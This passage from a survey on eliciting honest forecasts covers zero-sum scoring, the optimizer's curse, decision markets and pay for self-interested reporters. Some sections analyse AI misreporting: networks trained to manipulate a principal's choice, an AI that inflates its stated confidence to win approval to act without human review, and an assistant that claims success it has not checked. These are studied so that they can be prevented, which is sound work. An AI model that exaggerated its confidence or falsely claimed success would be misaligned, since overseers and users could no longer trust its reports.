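Hudson tested zero-sum training in the same simulated environment where ordinary training had taught networks to manipulate the principal's choice. The environment had eight options and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, which also depended on eight variables describing the situation.

The experiment compared ordinary training with two zero-sum versions. In the "exact" version, a network competed against an identical copy of itself whose predictions the training treated as fixed. In the other, Hudson had two slightly different predictions from the same network compete, using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to produce them.

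Ordinary training made the networks the most accurate about the options the principal took, but their accuracy across all options eventually fell and the principal's payoff leveled off. With either zero-sum version, accuracy across all options increased as well, and the payoff kept rising past that point. The differences in overall accuracy and payoff were statistically significant.

A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Hudson compared the two zero-sum versions with a third treatment, in which training no longer accounted for the predictions' effect on the choice. The exact version performed about the same as this treatment because it adjusts the network in almost the same way. The dropout version removed the manipulation faster and gave the principal a higher payoff. Its advantage was statistically significant over the third treatment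 but not over the exact version. Hudson suggests that when the two predictions differ slightly, the more accurate one gains from having the option tested, which helps the network correct old errors.

The results were similar when the principal averaged the predictions, when more than two networks competed, and when the networks first trained on historical data. The experiments confirm that zero-sum scoring removes the incentive Hudson built into the training. Developers can get much of the same benefit without a competition if they know how predictions affect the choice and can exclude that effect from training. Zero-sum scoring would be more useful for a program that searches for high-scoring predictions on its own, but the experiments did not include one. They also tested only small disagreements between versions of the same network, a much easier case than rivals with different information.

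### Does competition improve on decision scoring rules?

Oesterheld, who co-wrote the work on decision scoring rules, questioned whether zero-sum scoring has a practical advantage over simpler methods. A principal with two reporters can pay one a share of the reward for recommending an option and pay the other an ordinary proper score for predicting its outcome. This also elicits the best option and its full outcome distribution, even if the reporters have different information.

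Hudson replies with the objection from the previous section, that paying a share of the reward requires a utility function. Oesterheld had responded that the principal can look at one reporter's predictions for every option, choose for itself, and then grade only the outcome it gets. Under zero-sum scoring, the principal never has to grade an outcome, but it must decide which of several predicted distributions it prefers. Oesterheld considers this harder than grading one outcome, because a realistic distribution covers a huge number of possible outcomes.

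Hudson also argued that it is safer for a person to see the predicted consequences before choosing than to leave the choice to a formula. Oesterheld agreed that this might be desirable, but said that a principal can also see the predictions before choosing when using a decision scoring rule. He also worried that reporters would look for options whose predictions appeal to people, and thought that people would judge a single outcome more reliably than a whole distribution.

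Oesterheld did accept that zero-sum scoring has one clear advantage, which is that it works for any consistent ranking of outcome distributions, including some that no decision scoring rule can handle. He did not think this mattered much, because he found it more plausible that a principal would want to maximize expected utility.

Oesterheld's case is stronger for a principal who maximizes expected utility and can grade the result reliably, because his method needs fewer assumptions about what the reporters know. Zero-sum scoring is more useful when the grade can be manipulated, because inflating the recorded reward does not by itself help a reporter in a zero-sum competition. A reporter that can influence the outcome could still gain by making its own prediction come true at its rival's expense.

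### Scoring against something the decision cannot change

The principal can avoid this problem by scoring reporters on a result that does not depend on its choice. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, study a principal with a private, imperfect signal about one of its options, such as a company's test of a product on a small group of customers. The reporters forecast the signal, and the principal scores them on it before taking the best option. The reporters must not know which option the signal is about, or they would have no reason to be careful about the others.

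Suppose a trial of the risky option succeeds with probability 2/3 if the option would pay 10, and with probability 1/3 if it would pay nothing. A reporter who believes the option has a 0.4 chance of paying should forecast that the trial will succeed with probability 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1/3 ≈ 0.47. If the principal knows how reliable the trial is, it can multiply this forecast by 3 and subtract 1 to recover the 0.4. The option's expected reward is then 0.4 × 10 = 4.

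The incentive to report honestly is also weaker. A reporter who wants the option to look worth only 1 must lower its forecast for the trial by 0.1, which raises its expected squared error by 0.01. If the principal could score a forecast of the option's own success, the same lie would raise the expected squared error by 0.09.

In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulation, three programs learned to forecast such a signal while the principal learned how to use their forecasts. After about 5 million rounds, the principal chose as well as an ideal reasoner with access to everyone's information. If the principal has no signal, it can give one adviser a share of the reward in return for that adviser's signal, and have the other advisers forecast it. It can also obtain signals from two reporters by paying them when they agree, with a correction that removes the benefit of always giving the same answer. Both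 methods fail if the participants collude.

In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) applies the same principle to paid advice that language models help to evaluate. An adviser's report may influence the decision, but not the result used to pay that adviser. For example, a company might use reports from several software providers to choose one, then base the payment on hidden tests. Ordinary proper scoring works again if a report cannot change the probabilities of the result it is scored on. Della Penna treats randomized choice, zero-sum scoring and forecasts of a separate signal as interchangeable ways to achieve this.

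In practice, some influence may remain, for example because the evaluator has read the adviser's report. Della Penna proves that if this influence changes the probability of any result by at most ε, and payments vary by at most L, the advantage of honesty shrinks by no more than 2Lε. In the trial of the risky option, with payments between 0 and 1, honesty earns only 0.01 more than claiming that the option is worth 1, so the theorem guarantees that honesty pays more only if ε is below half a percentage point.

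## Why can honest estimates mislead once they are used to choose?

Randomized choice and competition between reporters can remove the reward for lying, but honest estimates still contain errors. A principal who picks the option with the highest estimate will often pick one whose estimate happened to be too high. Even an error-free estimate can mislead if it measures something slightly different from what the principal needs to know.

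### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the first of these effects the optimizer's curse. In an example from their 2006 paper, *The Optimizer's Curse*, three options are all worth exactly 0. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the estimate of any particular option is right on average. But the highest estimate is negative only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a principal who believes it will, on average, expect 0.85 and get 0. The gap grows with the number of options, to about 1.5 for ten and, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, about 2 for thirty.

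The same thing happens with any unbiased estimates. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate of the truly best option, so on average it is at least that option's true value. The option the principal takes cannot be worth more than that, so its estimate is too high on average, unless the errors are too small to affect the choice.

The curse weakens as the options' true values get further apart, because errors then change the choice less often. The table shows this for three options with evenly spaced true values and the same errors as before. The numbers come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaced faulty simulation results in the original paper.

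| Gap between neighboring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of taking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For a gap of 1, the original paper gave a disappointment of only 0.22, which matches the amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the value of the best option. The principal's actual disappointment is larger because the principal sometimes chooses a worse option.

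### Shrinking the estimates

To correct for the curse, the principal needs to know what such options are usually worth. Suppose their true values follow a normal distribution with mean c and variance τ², which is called the prior. Each estimate v is the true value μ plus an independent normal error with variance σ². The corrected estimate is

c + k(v − c), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

This moves every estimate toward the prior mean, and moves it further when the errors are large.

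The formula comes from choosing k so that the remaining error, μ − c − k(v − c), is uncorrelated with v. The covariance of μ and v is τ², and the variance of v is τ² + σ². The covariance of the remaining error with v is therefore τ² − k(τ² + σ²), which is zero for the k above. Since all these quantities are normal, the remaining error is also independent of v and averages zero whatever v is, even if the principal looks only at the option with the highest v.

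For example, suppose the prior mean is 0 and both variances are 1, so k is one half. The highest of three raw estimates averages 1.20, but that option's true value averages only 0.60. Halving the estimate removes the bias.

If all the estimates are equally reliable, shrinking them leaves their order unchanged, so it matters only when the principal compares the best of them with something else, such as an option of known value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that when some estimates are less reliable than others, shrinking can change which option comes first. Suppose projects are worth 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A careful estimate of 6, whose error has a standard deviation of 1, shrinks to 4.5. A rough estimate of 8, whose error has a standard deviation of 3, shrinks to 3.5. The principal should choose the first project, and should prefer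 a sure 4 to the second.

The correction removes the bias only if the prior and the error variances are right, and then only on average over the options the prior describes. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1 but the three options at hand all happen to be worth 0, the highest corrected estimate still averages 0.42. The principal can estimate the prior from the options themselves, because the variance of the raw estimates should be τ² + σ². Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical model, which does this, and so did a similar paper published a year later, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of the later paper. But three options are too few to show reliably how much options usually vary.

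A principal also has to decide what the correction is for. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, distinguishes between predicting how the winning treatment will perform, estimating how far it falls short of the truly best treatment, and minimizing that shortfall. Corrections reduce bias but usually make the estimate more variable, and a method that works well when treatments have small effects does worse when they have none. A company that will adopt the winner anyway still needs an accurate forecast for its budget. If all the treatments were tested equally well, shrinking every result by the same proportion won't help a company choose among them.

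### Why one reporter's beliefs need no correction

The corrected estimate is the posterior mean, which is the expected value given both the prior and the evidence. A reporter who states its posterior mean has already shrunk its estimate. If the principal chooses using only that reporter's numbers, learning which option ranked highest gives the reporter no new information. The expected reward of the chosen option therefore still equals the stated estimate, however many options there were.

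Proper scoring rules reward this kind of shrinking. In the example where both variances are 1, raw estimates have an average squared error of 1, and halving them reduces it to 0.5.

Comparing several reporters can reintroduce the curse even if each one's beliefs are correct given what they know. Suppose two analysts study the same project, whose value comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each sees the value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution, and correctly reports half of what they see. A principal who believes the higher report will expect 0.28 on average from a project that is worth 0 on average. The higher report is more likely to contain a lucky error, and its author cannot correct for this without knowing what the other analyst saw. A principal who could see both observations should estimate the value as their sum divided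 by three.

The same error occurs in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the value of an oil field tends to win the field. It also limits Hudson's optimistic-max rule, because the highest estimate for an option may be an honest mistake.

Analysts who each study a different, unrelated option avoid this problem if they all use the right prior. But if one reports raw estimates while the others shrink theirs, the principal will choose that analyst's options too often. Asking every analyst for a track record as well as an estimate would help the principal work out how much to shrink each one's reports.

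### Programs that learn from their own highest estimates

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Q-learning, a method from 1989, stores a value estimate for every action in every situation. After each action, the program moves its estimate for that action toward a target, which is the reward it received plus the highest estimate among the actions available next. It first multiplies that highest estimate by a discount factor, such as 0.9, because later rewards count for less.

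Suppose the three next actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the target is too high by 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 0.76. The program later passes this error back when it uses the inflated estimate to evaluate the preceding action. If this happened at every step and the errors never shrank, the overestimate would grow to 0.76/(1 − 0.9), or about 7.6.

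With enough experience, a simple program's errors shrink and the bias disappears, but this can take a very long time. Hado van Hasselt showed this in 2010 with a simulated roulette game in which a one-dollar bet loses about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning's estimates of the bets' value were still more than 20 dollars each.

Van Hasselt's solution, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and updates them from different experiences. To update A, the program finds the next action with the highest estimate in A, but puts B's estimate of that action into the target. A lucky error in A can still decide which action the program picks, but it is unrelated to the error in B, so B's estimate of that action is right on average. In the example with three worthless actions, the average target falls from 0.76 to 0. Statisticians do the same when they use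 one half of a sample to pick a winner and the other half to measure it.

Separating the two steps can make the estimate too low, because the target is the value of the best next action and the action chosen using A is sometimes a worse one. In Smith and Winkler's example, where the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate averages 1.22, but the action it belongs to is worth 0.54 less on average, or 0.68. Ordinary Q-learning would therefore overstate the best action's value by 0.22, and double Q-learning would understate it by 0.32. Double Q-learning has the clearest advantage when many actions are about equally good.

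The original forms of these methods are now of historical interest. In 2015, van Hasselt and colleagues at DeepMind adapted double Q-learning to neural networks that played Atari games. Later methods for controlling robots, such as TD3 and soft actor-critic, train two networks and use the lower of their estimates. If both estimates are unbiased and have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lower one is 0.56 too low on average. Designers accept this bias because the program learns to seek out whatever it overvalues, which makes overestimates more damaging.

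A program that can act will try an overvalued action and discover the mistake. If a program learns only from a fixed record of past decisions, it cannot test its estimates this way, so overestimates can persist. Developers mostly train language models by comparing the rewards of sampled answers, without taking a maximum over value estimates, which avoids this form of the problem. The problem returns when a program generates many answers and keeps the one that a learned grader scores highest.

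### When the principal will know more than the reporter

The optimizer's curse does not affect posterior means from a single reporter, because the principal chooses using only what that reporter knows. This reason no longer applies if the principal learns something else before choosing.

In the earlier example, the trial of the risky option succeeds with probability 2/3 if the option would yield a reward of 10 and 1/3 if it would not. Suppose the principal takes the option and scores the reporter's estimate only if the trial succeeds. A success raises the probability of that reward from 0.4 to about 0.57, so the option's average reward when the principal takes it is about 5.7. A reporter who must answer before the trial therefore gets the best expected score, under any strictly proper rule, by stating 5.7.

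The estimate of 5.7 is accurate for the reward that will follow if the principal takes this option, but a principal who took it without waiting for the trial would get only 4 on average. If another option were worth 5, reading the 5.7 as the value of acting now would lead to the wrong choice. A principal who waited for the trial and adjusted the 5.7 upward after a success would count the same evidence twice and expect 7.3.

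Statisticians write E[y | a] for the average reward in cases where the principal takes option a, and E[y | do(a)] for the average reward if something unrelated to the situation made the principal take a. The two differ whenever the choice depends on something that also affects the reward. An option can then look better than another even if it has no effect on the reward.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, gives an example of an election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush in which the winner has no effect on whether the United States suffers a nuclear attack. There are seven equally likely scenarios. Clinton wins in three and Bush wins in four, and an attack happens in one scenario for each winner. The probability of an attack is therefore 1/3 given a Clinton victory and 1/4 given a Bush victory. The probabilities differ because a coup in North Korea, which would remove the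 threat of attack, is more common in the scenarios where Bush wins.

If people agree on such common causes, they can adjust for them. The coup has a probability of 3/7. Given a Clinton victory, the chance of an attack is 0 with a coup and 1/2 without one, so the adjusted probability is 3/7 × 0 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 2/7. The same calculation gives 2/7 for Bush. But each additional common cause multiplies the number of conditional forecasts needed, and people may disagree about what the causes are.

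### The two coins

This gap matters most in decision markets like those Hanson suggested, where the principal refunds bets on the options it does not take. If we ignore interest, a trader should pay for a contract what it will be worth on average in the cases where the bet stands. Hanson has also proposed futarchy, a form of government based on such markets. Voters would decide how to measure national welfare, and the government would adopt the policies that the markets predicted would raise it.

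In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that this design has a fundamental flaw. In Dynomight's main example, the principal will flip one of two coins and wants heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. Each coin has a market for a contract that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. The principal flips the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other.

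Suppose everyone will learn the truth about coin B a day before the markets close. If B always lands heads, its price will rise to about 1 dollar, the principal will flip it, and the contract will pay. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and its holders will get their money back. Before the announcement, a contract on B is therefore a good purchase at any price below 1 dollar. A contract on A is worth only 60 cents, so the worse coin has the higher price.

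Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, ran this experiment. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter from the site, reports that the price of coin B soon rose to 90%. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts the result and allows for a probability α that the principal will flip the wrong coin even after the announcement. The fair price of B is then

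0.59(1 − α)/(0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α),

which is about 0.93 if α is 10%, and falls to 0.59 only if the principal's choice is no better than a coin toss.

In this version, the high early price does harm only if someone acts on it. By the time the markets close, everyone knows which coin is better, so the flip lands heads 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6 ≈ 84% of the time.

In Dynomight's second version, the bias can last until the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the markets close immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth about B comes out, so half of the time the principal has to choose before anyone knows the truth. As long as B has the higher price, a contract on it should cost 0.59/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 0.74, so if the markets close before the truth comes out, the principal flips B instead of A.

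With these numbers, the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But B would still have the higher price if its chance of being the heads coin were as low as 43%. If that chance were 45%, a principal who followed the prices would get heads 61.5% of the time overall, hardly more often than by always flipping A. A principal who flipped A unless B had proved to be the heads coin would get heads 69% of the time.

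### The impossibility claim

Dynomight also claims that no payment formula can solve the problem. Suppose the principal flips a coin only if its final price is at least 0.5 and otherwise refunds every bet. One trader thinks the price will reach 0.5 half the time, and that the coin's chance of heads is 60% when it does and 40% when it doesn't, which makes 50% overall. A second trader agrees, except that they put the chance at 20% when the price stays below 0.5, which makes 40% overall. The traders disagree only about flips that will never happen, so any payment formula gives both of them the same expected payment for every possible bid. The formula therefore cannot give each of them a strict incentive to bid their own overall estimate.

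The proof is sound, and it shows that the earlier point also applies to markets: nobody can test an estimate of a rejected option. The proof does not show that the principal will make the wrong choice. In the first coin experiment, the early price of B was a badly biased estimate of B's overall chance of heads, but the principal still flipped the better coin. The proof also requires that the market refund every bet when the price is low, so it does not cover markets that sometimes settle at random.

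### Hanson's reply

Hanson listed "decision selection bias" among the difficulties with decision markets as early as 2002, in a set of slides called *Conditional Markets*. His later post, *Decision Selection Bias*, illustrates it with a board that must decide whether to dismiss its chief executive. The company's share value with a dismissal and its value without one together form a point on a graph. Traders know only that the point lies somewhere inside an oval, but the board will know exactly where it is when it decides.

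A simplified version has only two possible situations.

| Situation | Probability | Share value if dismissed | Share value if kept | Board's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 100 | 90 | dismiss |
| Promising | 0.3 | 110 | 120 | keep |

Given only what the traders know, dismissing the chief executive is better, because a share would be worth 103 on average, against 99 otherwise. But traders expect the board to dismiss the chief executive only in the ordinary situation, so they will pay 100 for a share if there is a dismissal and 120 if there isn't. The prices therefore make keeping the chief executive look better.

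Hanson designed his example as a worst case and found that the recommendation was seldom wrong for ovals of other shapes. That is weak evidence about real companies, whose prospects may not resemble his ovals. A better argument for his position is that a well-informed board doesn't need the market's advice. The harm comes when traders wrongly expect the board to know more than they do, and the board follows their prices.

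According to Hanson, the bias arises only if new information appears after traders set the prices and before the principal decides. He advises principals to avoid that sequence. The principal can let people with inside information trade, announce the moment of decision in advance, and use only the prices from a short period just before it. If the time of decision is uncertain, as with the second pair of coins, the principal can hold a separate market just before each possible decision, with waiting as a third option. No news can then arrive between the price and the choice, so a contract on coin B costs 59 cents.

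Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals that the market would have approved, since rejecting a good change does less harm than adopting a bad one. On its own, this would have little effect. If a government approves half of all proposals, random rejections are only 2.5% of the total and ordinary rejections are 50%, so the ordinary ones would still largely determine the price. A commenter on the post pointed out that the bets would have to settle only if the decision was random. Commenters on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* propose a cheaper version, in which the principal opens 1,000 markets on different questions and lets only one, chosen at random, settle at much higher stakes.

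The Manifold newsletter agrees that the coin markets fail but compares the flaw to gerrymandering, a serious problem that people can guard against without giving up elections. It argues that the experiment depends on unusual conditions, including exactly known odds and a scheduled announcement. It also describes a second experiment, in which decision markets chose Manifold's moves in rock-paper-scissors against a user who had fixed each move before trading began. The markets won 4–3. Two evenly matched players would each win such a series half the time, so the result is weak evidence of how well the markets choose.

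### Can a market create the bias by itself?

Even if the market alone decides, traders may learn from the decision because it depends on what other traders know. That information can be about the effect of a proposal or the circumstances in which the market approves it, and each kind poses a different danger.

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post about organizations that let markets in their own tokens decide on proposals, gives an example in which approval depends on information about a proposal's effect. A proposer asks for $600,000 for a growth campaign. The campaign is worth $1.2 million if it includes a promotion by a major exchange, which has a 20% chance of happening, and $100,000 otherwise. On average, the campaign loses $280,000. But if traders expect approval only after the promotion has been confirmed, the price given approval will reflect a gain of $600,000.

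The post treats this as a way to pass a bad proposal, but a campaign that goes ahead only with the promotion is a good one. Each approval without the promotion costs $500,000, and traders who expect such approvals will lower the price accordingly. If the price given approval is accurate and the proposal's rejection reveals nothing else about the organization, approved proposals must still bring a gain on average. As with the coins, the principal may do worse than it could have, but no worse than if it always refused.

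Information about the circumstances removes this protection. Critics of futarchy argued in 2026 that markets can approve harmful policies because approval is a sign of good times. Suppose a company is equally likely to be worth 120, if business will be good, or 80, if it will be bad, and buying a grand headquarters would lower its value by 5 either way. If traders believe that the market would reject the purchase only on bad news, they will value the company at 80 if the purchase is rejected and at 95 if it is approved. The purchase goes ahead and the bets on rejection are refunded, so nobody finds out that the belief was wrong.

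A wealthy trader could try to profit from this mistake by buying contracts on rejection until their price passed 95. The company would then reject the purchase for reasons unrelated to its business, so contracts that cost the trader about 95 or less would be worth 100 on average. But the plan is safe only if the sellers know no more than the trader does. If they sell because they have heard that business will be bad, the contracts are worth less. The critics' argument therefore works best when information is scattered among many traders, which is also when a market would be most useful.

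Some traders do reason this way. In a reply to the post on token markets, one participant recalls a proposal for an organization called Kleros to hire a developer it did not need, at above-market pay. The direct cost might have been 1 or 2% of the organization's value, but he would have valued its tokens 5 to 10% lower if the proposal had passed, because passing would have shown that the organization approves such requests. Here the bias would have helped block a harmful proposal.

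### What each side has to assume

Dynomight's narrower conclusion is that a price need not equal the reward an option would cause. This requires only that traders expect the choice to depend on something they do not yet know, which is true of most markets until shortly before the decision. The broader conclusion, that decision markets cannot be relied on to choose well, also requires that this information still be missing when the principal reads the prices, and that it be important enough to reverse the order of the prices.

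In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson argues that nobody needs to work out what a policy causes, because a principal should take the option with the highest expected utility. This is right if the expectation uses everything the principal knows and the choice reveals nothing further about the circumstances, so Hanson has to assume that the principal can meet both conditions. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether a principal should ever count its own choice as evidence, a question raised by Newcomb's problem.

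A board could nearly meet Hanson's conditions by announcing when it will decide, letting its members trade, and committing to follow the final price. Traders with different private information could still learn something from the result, so the headquarters problem could remain. An election market falls much further short, because millions of voters decide for reasons that traders cannot see. Its prices forecast what will accompany each candidate's victory, and a voter who treats them as estimates of what each candidate would cause may choose the wrong candidate.

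## What happens when the reporter gains from being chosen or approved?

Decision markets can mislead a principal even if the traders care only about profit. Many reporters also care about the decision itself. A member of a hiring committee might exaggerate the chance that a candidate will accept another job, so that the committee makes its offer to someone the member prefers. A weather forecaster whose relative owns a banquet hall might exaggerate the chance of rain, so that the mayor holds a ceremony there instead of in the park. Craig Boutilier uses both examples in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, which works out how to pay such reporters so that they report truthfully.

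In Boutilier's model, the principal asks for the probability of an event that its decision cannot affect. It then makes the decision that looks best given the answer, and later sees whether the event happened.

Suppose a company asks a division head for the probability that demand for a new product will be high. Developing the product gains the company 4 if demand is high and loses it 6 if demand is low. If the probability is p, the expected gain is 4p − 6(1 − p) = 10(p − 0.6), so the company develops the product if the stated probability is at least 0.6. The division head's payment is minus the squared error of the stated probability, but running the project is also worth 0.04 to them on the same scale.

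A division head who believes the probability is 0.5 can state 0.6 instead. This raises their expected squared error by 0.1² = 0.01 but wins them a project worth 0.04 to them. The same lie benefits anyone who believes the probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. If all beliefs from 0 to 1 are equally common, the company would gain 0.8 on average from honest reports, but only 0.6 with these lies.

Paying more for accuracy reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the company quadrupled the score, the division head would still gain by lying for beliefs between 0.5 and 0.6, because even a small lie wins the whole project if it reaches the threshold. Keeping the threshold secret also helps only partly, because the division head can guess roughly where it is.

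### Deducting the reporter's stake

Boutilier's solution is to pay a proper score minus the reporter's utility from the decision taken. The reporter's total is then

(score − utility) + utility = score,

so honesty is best, as it would be for a reporter with no stake. The company would pay minus the squared error and charge the division head 0.04 if it develops the product. Stating 0.6 instead of 0.5 would still cost 0.01, and the charge would cancel the gain from the project.

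The deduction can also depend on the outcome. If the division head gains 0.10 from running the project when demand is high but loses 0.05 when demand is low, the company deducts 0.10 after high demand and adds 0.05 after low demand. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty best is a proper score minus the reporter's utility. This is because if honesty maximizes the reporter's total of payment plus utility, that total is itself a proper score.

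The reporter must also be willing to answer. A division head who expects the company to develop the product anyway might prefer to say nothing to avoid the penalties. To rule this out, an honest answer must be worth at least 0.04 to them in total. Their expected squared error is never more than 0.25, so paying them a fixed fee of 0.29 is enough.

The cheapest rule that ensures participation pays the division head 0.04 if the company rejects the project and nothing if it goes ahead. The head then has no reason to lie, but also no reason to work out an accurate probability. Compensation costs more when the reporter's interests conflict strongly with the principal's. Boutilier therefore recommends asking people who have little at stake or who want the same decisions as the principal. Giving the reporter a share of the reward is one way to better align their interests.

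The company may know only roughly how much the project is worth to the division head. Suppose it knows each of the head's utilities to within an interval of width δ, and always deducts the midpoint. Boutilier shows that the head can then gain at most δ by lying. Since a lie of size d lowers their expected score by d² under squared error, they will never misstate the probability by more than √δ. If δ is 0.01, the lie is at most 0.1, so it can change the decision only if their belief is within 0.1 of the threshold. The company then loses at most 10 × 0.1 = 1 from a wrong decision. A proper score that puts more weight on thresholds near 0.6 would reduce this maximum loss further.

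### Moving the bar

Some principals cannot change what the reporter receives. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) considers an AI program that asks for permission to act without human review. Its training has already determined how strongly it favors stating its confidence accurately and how strongly it favors getting permission. The overseer can choose only the approval rule q(r), the probability of approval after a report of r.

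A reporter who believes the action will succeed with probability p chooses r to maximize

γq(r) − βD(p, r).

Here γ is the value of approval, β is the weight on accuracy, and D(p, r) is the Bregman divergence between belief and report, which is (r − p)² under squared error. Only the ratio γ/β, the value of approval in units of accuracy, matters. The division head's numbers apply here too. The ratio is 0.04, and the principal wants to approve actions with a success chance above 0.6.

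In the model, the principal learns whether the action succeeded even after refusing approval, perhaps because a person reviewed the action and then carried it out. If the principal scored only approved actions, the problem with the max rule would return. An honest report of 0.9 would bring an average penalty of 0.09, more than the reporter gains from approval, so the reporter would understate its confidence to avoid approval.

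Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the best approval rule is never affine (its graph is never a single straight line) unless approval is worth too much to the reporter. To sort good actions from bad ones, the rule must never approve reports below 0.6. If it sometimes approved reports of 0.5, a reporter who believed 0.5 could sometimes get a bad action approved by reporting honestly, with no loss of accuracy. But a straight line that is zero for all reports below 0.6 is zero everywhere, so the principal would approve nothing.

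They also prove that honesty is always best only if every report has the same chance of approval. A principal who uses the reports to decide must therefore expect some of them to be false. The principal can still sort perfectly because it can predict how reporters will exaggerate. It needs to find the report r₀ at which exaggerating would cost a reporter at the threshold exactly as much as approval is worth:

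(r₀ − 0.6)² = 0.04, so r₀ = 0.8.

Lovén and Tarkoma call this the reserve report. The table shows what happens if the principal approves every report of 0.8 or more.

| Belief | Cost of stating 0.8 | Best report | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0900 | 0.50 | no |
| 0.59 | 0.0441 | 0.59 | no |
| 0.61 | 0.0361 | 0.80 | yes |
| 0.70 | 0.0100 | 0.80 | yes |
| 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.90 | yes |

Reporters with beliefs below 0.6 would lose more by exaggerating enough to reach the bar than they would gain from approval, while those with beliefs between 0.6 and 0.8 exaggerate just enough to reach it. The principal makes the right decision every time, although many reports are false.

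The method works for every strictly proper score, but the right bar depends on the score. Under the logarithmic score, with approval again worth 0.04 in units of that score, the bar should be about 0.73. A principal who used 0.8 instead would wrongly refuse reporters with beliefs between 0.6 and about 0.68. The bar does not depend on how common different beliefs are, unlike the best reserve price in an auction, which depends on how much bidders are likely to value the item.

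The probability of approval can rise gradually, rather than jump from 0 to 1 at a report of 0.8, if it rises steeply enough. Lovén and Tarkoma call the smallest sufficient steepness the critical slope. Under squared error, it is 2 divided by the distance between the threshold and the bar, which here is 2/0.2 = 10. The probability would have this slope if it rose in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.7 to 1 at 0.8.

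With a gentler slope, reporters just above the threshold don't exaggerate enough to make approval certain, so the principal sometimes refuses good actions. When the slope falls slightly short of the critical slope, the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall, so a small shortfall does little harm. If all beliefs are equally common, the principal can limit the loss to less than 0.02% of its possible gain with a slope of 9, and to about 3.5% with a slope of 5.

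### When approval is worth too much

The highest possible report is 1, and stating it lowers the expected score of a reporter whose belief is at the threshold of 0.6 by (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If approval is worth more than that, no bar can separate good actions from bad ones. If it is worth 0.25, for example, every reporter with a belief above 0.5 will claim to be certain, even with the bar at 1. The logarithmic score puts no limit on the expected loss from exaggerating, because its penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite.

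The principal can still sort the actions by approving a claim of certainty only some of the time. With a prize of 0.25, it should approve such claims with probability 0.16/0.25 = 64%. The chance of approval is then worth 0.16, so only reporters whose true estimate is above 0.6 gain by claiming certainty. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no other rule that refuses all the bad actions does better.

But the principal may gain more by approving some bad actions than by refusing them all. If all beliefs are equally common, the rule that refuses them all gives the principal 64% of its possible gain. Approving every claim of certainty would give it about 94%, because the bad actions let through would have success chances between 0.5 and 0.6 and lose little on average. If the principal can influence the program's training, a better solution is to put more weight on accuracy or less on getting permission.

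### Right decisions from wrong numbers

With the bar at 0.8, a report of exactly 0.8 could come from any belief between 0.6 and 0.8. If those beliefs are equally common, actions reported at 0.8 succeed about 70% of the time. No formula can recover the original beliefs, because all these reporters give the same number. Reports below 0.6 and above 0.8 are still honest.

A straight-line approval rule, in which the probability of approval equals the report, has the opposite effect. Under squared error, the reporter does best to report its belief plus 0.02, unless that belief is already close to 1. The principal can subtract 0.02 to recover the belief exactly. But under this rule, the principal would approve an action with a 30% chance of success 32% of the time.

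False reports do no harm if the principal uses them only to approve or refuse and then discards them. Lovén and Tarkoma give three situations in which false reports cause harm. A doctor might rely on a triage score that a program has inflated to get its recommendation approved. Someone might average several forecasts that all exaggerate in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel. An insurer might use a falsely reported number to set a premium.

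*Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) argues that company budgets have a similar problem. When pay depends on how results compare with a target, managers and their superiors lie while setting the target. The budget then no longer contains the unbiased information that different parts of the company need to coordinate.

A principal who needs accurate numbers has to change the payment. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that every mechanism that produces honest reports in their setting amounts to a proper score minus a charge for approval, equal to what approval is worth to the reporter. Boutilier proposed the same deduction. If approval is worth 0.16 or less, the charge makes the reports honest but leads to no better decisions than moving the approval bar. Above 0.16, it also leads to better decisions than moving the bar. But a program with no budget, whose rewards come from training that the overseer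 does not control, cannot pay the charge.

### Bonuses for claimed results

These remedies require someone other than the reporter to observe the outcome. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) considers AI assistants that tell users whether a task succeeded. If an assistant gets a bonus for each success it claims and nobody checks, its best policy is always to claim success, however small the bonus. Adding a proper scoring rule would not help, because the assistant, like the resident asked to value a park, could get a perfect score by supplying a result that matches its forecast.

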